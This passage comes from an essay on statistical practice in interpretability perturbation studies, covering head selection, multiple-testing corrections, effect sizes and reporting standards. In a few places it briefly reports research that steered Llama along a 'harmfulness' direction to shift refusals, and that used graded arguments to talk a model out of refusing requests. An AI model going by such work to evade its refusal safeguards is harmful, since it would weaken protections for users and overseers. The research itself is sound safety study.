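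The held-out data must stay out of every stage of the search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests 192 heads individually, keeps 48, and then adds as many as 12 of them to a set, one at a time. This can take about 700 comparisons, all on the selection data. By contrast, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chooses the best of six directions at each layer using the same held-out data on which it reports results, and notes that this favours every layer equally. The comparison between layers may be fair, but each layer's score could be too high by up to about 1.3 standard errors.

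Huang's two sets of prompts came from one template, so they don't show whether the heads matter for other kinds of prompt. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used a harder test, with four kinds of misleading cue that make models abandon correct answers. The researchers chose eight heads using three kinds of cue, then patched those heads on the fourth. This recovered 81% to 98% of the correct answers in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-9B, compared with 1% to 6% for random heads.

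Held-out prompts can't reveal a faulty measurement, because the wrong ranking it produces could be just as stable on new prompts as a correct one. Huang found that one natural way to program head ablation deletes part of the attention block's output after the block has mixed the heads together. Selecting five heads with this version gave none of the heads that the correct version gave, and the two versions' effects had a correlation of only 0.057.

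**Corrections for multiple tests** differ in what they guarantee. Suppose the four smallest of 144 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.0013, and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143 and so on, stopping at the first failure, so it accepts only one result here. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results to 5%. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/144$ and accepts the $k$ smallest, which here means all four. In tests with planted effects, *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found that Benjamini–Hochberg detected more of the effects than Holm but with much lower precision.

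Researchers also have to decide which tests to include when correcting for multiple comparisons. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), one result is significant if the correction covers only the main hypotheses, but not if it covers every comparison in the paper. Correcting only for the reported tests doesn't account for the search over layers, heads or strengths that led to them. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that correction doesn't change point estimates, so an exaggerated effect stays exaggerated.

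**Pre-registration** means writing down predictions and decision rules before seeing the data. Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their probe had to beat the best of several simple baselines in at least 12 of 20 areas of regulation. An early calculation gave 13. After they restored a missing baseline and fixed a rounding error, the count fell to 11, so they reported a failure. Without the rule, they could truthfully have written that the probe beat the baselines in most areas.

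Huang also tested whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The first run gave a difference of 0.139 nats (p = 0.078). A single larger run, which Huang had committed to in advance, gave 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), so Huang did not claim that the heads are specific to copying in GPT-2.

Pre-registration in this field is often informal. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) explains that its registrations are timestamped files in the project's own repository, with a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint of the contents), rather than entries in a public registry. Readers can't tell from such a record whether a researcher left out other registrations that failed. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists all its registered predictions, including the ones that failed.

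Reporting results for every layer tested lets readers see whether the best layer is clearly better than the rest or only slightly better. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), layer 48 is marginally the best by log-probability and layer 44 by the choices the model makes. Reporting only one layer would have hidden how much the best layer depends on the output measure.

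Researchers can also choose layers without looking at the steering results. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by how well their activations separate the two kinds of training example. For one way of building the vectors, the top-ranked layer gave a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement, using 5 runs instead of 110. The best layer's improvement may be inflated, because that layer was chosen for having the largest improvement in the full sweep.

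### The case for exploration

The remedies above allow researchers to search for the layer, head or strength that matters, but limit what they can claim about the one they select. Researchers can reasonably say that they need to search, because nobody knows in advance which head or layer matters and finding out is the purpose of the work. Gelman and Carlin also consider it unreasonable to expect researchers to plan every analysis ahead.

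Researchers can label a result exploratory to warn readers not to take its p-value at face value, but the label doesn't correct the exaggerated estimate or show how many candidates they tried. Other papers may also cite the estimate without the label. A follow-up study planned around the exaggerated estimate can also be too small. The number of prompts needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a team that assumes an effect twice the true size will use a quarter of the prompts it needs.

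Confirming a result often takes little computing time. Huang's whole procedure took about three minutes on one processor without a graphics card. When new prompts are hard to get, a researcher can split the existing ones in half. This raises the standard error of the final estimate by 41% and makes the search somewhat more likely to pick the wrong head.

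## Effect sizes and what a report should state

An effect that replicates on new prompts may still be too small to matter. A p-value can't rule this out, because with enough prompts even a negligible effect gives a tiny p-value. Readers also need an effect size, which measures how large the effect is. Perturbation studies use at least six kinds of effect size, which can rank the same two effects differently.

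### Six effect sizes on two invented results

Suppose that in experiment A, ablating the tested component raises the loss by 0.006 nats. Ablating each of twenty control components raises it by 0.001 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, and none reaches 0.006. Corrupting the prompt raises it by 0.010 nats. In experiment B, ablating the tested component raises the loss by 0.6 nats. Ablating the controls raises it by 0.042 nats for each of nineteen components and by 1.2 nats for the twentieth. Corrupting the prompt raises it by 5 nats.

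| Effect size | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw change | Tested effect minus average control effect | 0.005 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Share of the clean-to-corrupted range | Tested effect divided by the effect of corrupting the prompt | 60% | 12% |
| Log ratio | Logarithm of tested effect divided by average control effect | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cohen's d | Raw change divided by the standard deviation | 5 | 1.9 |
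| Probability of superiority | Chance that a tested effect exceeds a random control effect | 100% | 95% |
| Rank among controls | Place of the tested effect when sorted with the controls | 1st of 21 | 2nd of 21 |

B's component does a hundred times as much damage as A's, but only the raw change shows this. The log ratio is the same for both, and the other four measures give a larger effect for A's component.

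Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, so 5 sounds enormous. Yet an extra 0.005 nats raises perplexity by only 0.5%, which may well be trivial. A's d is high because its controls hardly vary. It measures how easily we can tell the component from the controls, which is a different question from how much the component matters. (The effect would matter if the 0.005 were an average of 5 nats on one token in a thousand, and that token decided whether the model refuses a dangerous request.)

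A paper that reports d also has to specify which standard deviation it divided by. Suppose the mean effects of two ablations differ by 0.02 nats. Each ablation's effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across prompts, and the two effects have a correlation of 0.98. Dividing the mean difference by 0.1 gives d = 0.2, while dividing it by the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences, 0.02, gives d = 1.0.

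The raw change is the hardest measure to inflate, but readers may not know how large an effect in nats is, so it helps to translate at least one typical effect into probabilities. For example, a loss increase of 0.005 nats means that the probability of a correct answer falls from 50% to 49.75%, while a KL divergence of 0.005 nats can mean that a choice between two tokens shifts from 50/50 to 55/45.

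The share of the range also has the problems of small denominators, and some researchers clip it to between 0% and 100%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips the score for each prompt because the method's guarantees require bounded scores. But clipping changes the quantity being estimated. If a patch recovers 50% on half of the prompts and −50% on the other half, the average is 0% without clipping and 25% with it.

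The probability of superiority does not measure the size of a difference. It is 100% whether every tested effect exceeds the controls by 0.0001 nats or by 10. It can also be low for an important component. Suppose ablating a component raises the loss by 5 nats on 5% of prompts and has no effect on the others, while ablating a control raises it by 0.001 nats on every prompt. The probability of superiority across prompts is then 5%, even though the component's mean effect is 250 times the control's.

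Rank has the same limitation, but a single extreme control can't distort it much, whereas one does distort d in experiment B. A sensible default is to report the raw change first, then the rank or another comparison with the controls. A log ratio or d can follow, but neither should be reported alone.

### Magnitude and rate

KL divergence and the change in loss measure magnitude, so they can keep growing as a perturbation gets more disruptive. The share of changed answers is a rate, and each prompt counts toward it at most once. Suppose only two tokens are possible. One perturbation lowers the top token's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 on every prompt, and another lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49. The first perturbation produces a KL divergence about 280 times as large as the second (0.226 nats against 0.0008), but it changes no answers, while the second changes all of them.

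Noël tested how strongly each of the two kinds of measure depends on unembedding alignment, using 1,500 SAE latents and the same runs of the model for both. The unembedding is the final step that turns the residual stream into logits. A latent is well aligned if its direction changes some tokens' logits much more than others' through the unembedding alone, without the effects of later layers. For a direction $d$, the alignment is $\sqrt{d^\top C d}$, where $C$ is the covariance of the model's token vectors.

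| Measure | Correlation with alignment |
|---|---|
| KL divergence per unit of length | 0.328 |
| KL divergence | 0.295 |
| Size of the change in the top token's probability | 0.232 |
| Whether the top token changed | 0.100 |

The first correlation is 3.3 times the last. Noël attributes this to rates saturating, because once the answer has changed, a stronger push can't change it again. The third row supports this, since it measures a change in probability, which can't exceed 1, and its correlation lies between the first and last. But ablation changed the top token only 1.7% to 11% of the time, and rare events give noisy measurements, which also lower a correlation. Noël concludes that these data can't separate the two explanations. The factor of 3.3 is also imprecise because its denominator, 0.100, is small. Even if the latents are independent, sampling error means the true correlation could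 be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.15, so the true factor could be 2 or 6.

A rate can also hide which way an effect goes. Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a "harmfulness" direction and counted how many replies flipped between compliance and refusal. Steering along this direction flipped none of 100 replies, although it moved every reply's margin the same way. Random directions of equal length pushed the margins towards zero and flipped many replies. Flip counts alone would make the random directions look more important than the tested one.

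Noël recommends reporting a magnitude and a rate together. That costs nothing extra, because the same runs give both.

### Matching the summary to the claim

| Claim | Summary | Control | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage | Mean change in nats, with the share from the largest 5% of effects | Other components of the same kind | Over texts, not tokens; extreme cases listed separately |
| Typical effect | Median, or Hodges–Lehmann ratio between groups | Components or directions matched for dose | Over latents or components |
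| Specificity | Effect on the target minus effect elsewhere, and rank among controls | Matched controls given the same search | For the difference, with the number of controls |
| Ranking of components | Agreement between rankings on new prompts and seeds | The same tokens and replacement rule for all | Over prompts and, for claims about a recipe, trained networks |
| Safety-relevant worst case | Largest effect found, and the rate above a stated level of harm | Random perturbations given the same search | Upper limit on the rate |

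In the last row, finding no harmful case among $n$ prompts gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate of harm. If none of 300 prompts causes harm, the rate on similar prompts could still be about 1%. The limit doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for a prompt that causes harm.

### Published reporting proposals

Several researchers have proposed what papers on network internals should report. Miller (2024) makes a related proposal for ordinary model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and most of it also applies here if prompts take the place of test questions.

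| Proposal | What to report or check |
|---|---|
| Noël | The token position and number of positions; effect per unit of length; results without special tokens, after checking the dictionary's explained variance; the range across ways of training the dictionary |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Positive controls; another outcome that the same intervention should change; the smallest detectable effect, calculated before the run; the layer relative to where the model commits to its answer |
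| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | The question, the kinds of explanation allowed and the error measure; the error that remains; every explanation that fits equally well; uncertainty; comparison with null networks; the scope of the claim |
| Méloux and colleagues | Overlap between circuits and variation in their error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets; sensitivity to settings and to the strength of the intervention |
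| Asiaee | The populations of inputs and interventions; an interval that stays valid if the researcher keeps checking |
| Miller | Standard errors with the numbers of questions and clusters; paired differences; the smallest detectable effect |

Sources broadly agree that a report should state what an effect size is averaged over. It should also state the sign convention, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, subtracts the score under intervention from the normal score, while Méloux and colleagues do the reverse.

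The proposals differ most over which variation to report. Asiaee asks the researcher to fix one target and gives an interval for it, while Noël asks for results under several defensible choices. In Noël's data, eight comparisons between trained and partly frozen dictionaries gave ratios from 1.007 to 2.297, and a narrow interval around any one of them would not have shown this spread. The largest ratios came from a dictionary that uses half as many latents at once, so each latent contributes more to the reconstruction. I would want a report to include both an interval for the main comparison and the range across reasonable alternatives.

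Miller and Asiaee also give different advice on intervals. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for most tests, because a mean over many questions is roughly normally distributed. That approximation is reasonable for test scores between 0 and 1 but risky for a few hundred heavy-tailed effects. Asiaee is concerned with researchers who check results as they arrive and stop when they look good. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

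For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee's fixed-sample formula gives a 95% interval of ±0.05 with 738 independent tests. With the same number of tests, the simplest of Asiaee's intervals that remain valid under constant checking would be wider, at about ±0.11. In Asiaee's experiments, a method that adapts to the observed variance reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

If a tested component and its control run on the same prompts, the researcher should follow Miller's advice and pair the results by computing the difference on each prompt. When the two sets of effects have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller gives the reduction as a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.) Clustering increases the uncertainty instead. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing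 for clusters tripled Miller's standard error.

Miller and Reblitz-Richardson both recommend calculating the smallest effect a study can reliably detect, which is about 2.8 standard errors for 80% power at the 5% level. Without this figure, "no effect" could mean that the effect is small or that the study was too weak to find it. Rauba and colleagues similarly warn that a non-significant result from their test doesn't show that two sets of answers have the same distribution. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, the interval for a ratio ran from −2.3 to 4.9. A calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number of extra prompts would narrow it enough to be useful, because the denominator had saturated.

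Reblitz-Richardson makes two checks that the other proposals lack. The first compares a patch's effects on two behaviours. In Llama, a patch that should have changed refusal had erratic effects, with a median of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same patch consistently changed the model's moral judgements, so the patch worked. Its effect on refusal was erratic because the model already refused 83% to 100% of those requests. The second check compares layers. Patching layer 16 gave a difference of 1.03 between Llama and OLMo on a measure of how lopsided refusal is, but patching layer 12 gave a difference of only 0.26. Llama's answer was already determined before layer 16.

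*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also considers what effect sizes are evidence for. Several explanations may fit the same results equally well, so the paper recommends listing them all, which is feasible for a toy network but hard for a language model.

Conference rules cover much less. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with each paper. Under the guidelines reproduced in Roll and colleagues' checklist, authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they were calculated, what assumptions were made, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. Authors should also avoid symmetric bars that reach impossible values. A mean KL divergence of 0.010 nats with a standard error of 0.008 would break this rule, because its 95% interval would start at −0.006. Authors may answer "no" on the checklist if they justify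 it, and *paper information checklist*, a copy of the instructions, lists the amount of computation required as an acceptable reason. A paper can follow all the error-bar guidance and still use a weak control or report only its best layer.

### An invented claim from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, researchers studying a model with 144 attention heads claim that "Head 7.3 is nine times as important as other heads for recalling capital cities." They zeroed each head in turn on 200 prompts, four for each of 50 countries, and chose the head whose zeroing raised the loss on the correct answer the most. For comparison, they zeroed one other head, chosen at random.

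The researchers need to define the estimand before they improve the estimate. A suitable estimand is the mean increase, across countries, in this model's loss on the capital's name when the head's average output replaces its actual output. They then correct the comparison one step at a time.

| Change to the analysis | Head 7.3 | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 nats | 0.04 nats | 9.0 |
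| Mean ablation instead of zeros | 0.27 | 0.036 | 7.5 |
| 100 new countries, four prompts each | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5.0 |
| 20 control heads, matched for dose | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |

Replacing the output with zeros had itself added some damage. Testing on new countries removes the exaggeration that came from choosing the largest of 144 estimates. Ablating each of the 20 control heads moves the residual stream about as far as ablating head 7.3 does. Ablating one of these control heads raises the loss by 0.23 nats, more than ablating head 7.3 does.

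Prompts about the same country have similar effects, so the 400 new prompts are not independent observations. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.018 nats for head 7.3, while averaging within countries first gives 0.030. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval for the head's effect is 0.14 to 0.26 nats. The control average has a standard error of 0.005 nats, and the two means have a correlation of 0.3. Fieller's method gives an interval of 2.8 to 5.3 for the ratio of the head's effect to the control average. The original ratio of 9 is well above this range. The paired difference between the two is 0.15 nats, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.21. A study of this size would probably not detect a difference below 0.08 nats.

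The researchers also find that five of the 100 countries account for 30% of the total effect, and that the median country's effect is 0.12 nats. The tail is moderate, so they can report the mean if they give the median beside it. The model's first choice is correct on 81% of prompts normally and 74% with the head ablated. Ablating head 7.3 raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.004 nats, compared with 0.003 for the control heads, so the damage is not general.

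The sentence to publish would be:

> In this model, mean-ablating head 7.3 raised the loss on capital cities by 0.20 nats (95% interval 0.14 to 0.26), measured on 100 countries not used to choose the head. The average increase for 20 heads matched for dose was 0.05 nats, and one of them had a larger effect than head 7.3.

The next sentence can give the median, the accuracies, the result on ordinary text, and the ratio of 4.0 with its interval. The revision omits the phrase "as important as other heads" because one of only 20 comparable heads mattered more than head 7.3. It also omits any suggestion that head 7.3 would play this role in another model, since the researchers tested only one.

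### What stricter reporting costs

Most of this takes little compute. In the example, the confirmation takes 8,800 runs of the model (400 prompts, each with no ablation and with 21 different heads ablated), while the original search took 29,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can resample stored activations instead of running the model again. Retraining is the exception, and it is better to limit the claim to one network than to require retraining. The same paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

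A more serious problem is false assurance, since a paper can report every statistic and still be wrong. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) describes an experiment with 5 seeds and a follow-up with 20, which gave p-values below 0.00001. The same effect appeared in both, but it came from a difference in sample size. The extra seeds made the estimate more precise without correcting this error, which only a control with a matching sample size exposed.

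Confidence intervals can also be misleadingly narrow. Reblitz-Richardson tried to talk a model out of refusing seven requests and failed every time. Every bootstrap resample of seven failures also contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval had zero width. An exact 95% interval for 0 out of 7 extends from 0% to 41%. When the researcher used arguments of graded strength, the strongest arguments changed the model's decision on 6 of 10 requests.

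Checklists don't catch everything, either. In an earlier paper, Reblitz-Richardson reported that a measure of fragility differed 7- to 15-fold between late and early layers. Correcting for the typical size of activations at each layer reduced this to about twofold. The mistake was found by rereading after publication, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the written protocol would have caught it. The protocol's record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed, so the number missed is unknown.

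Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the growth of statistical rules in the conference checklist, which had a single line about error bars in 2021, but accepts that it is worth checking whether a result is stable across random seeds. The objection has some force because authors under deadline can add an error bar without asking what it measures. But most errors in perturbation studies come from the choice of control, dose or token, and authors can follow a rule to state those choices without running a significance test.

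Some effects are so large that a plot is enough. When deleting one weight ruins a model, as with the super weight in Llama-7B, a p-value adds nothing. The plot should still show the individual controls, because a large ratio can come from one extreme observation. Even then, the plot shows only that the effect exists, not its cause. In Noël's data on how far a latent's effect carries forward, the KL divergence three tokens later was 38% of its value at the ablated token for latents at layer 5 and 2% for latents at layer 24. Four points are enough to show that 18-fold decline. Noël had predicted its shape by assuming that effects spread in proportion to the number of layers remaining, but the predicted values were wrong by factors of about 2 and 8. Noël therefore treats the decline as solid but doesn't claim to know its cause.
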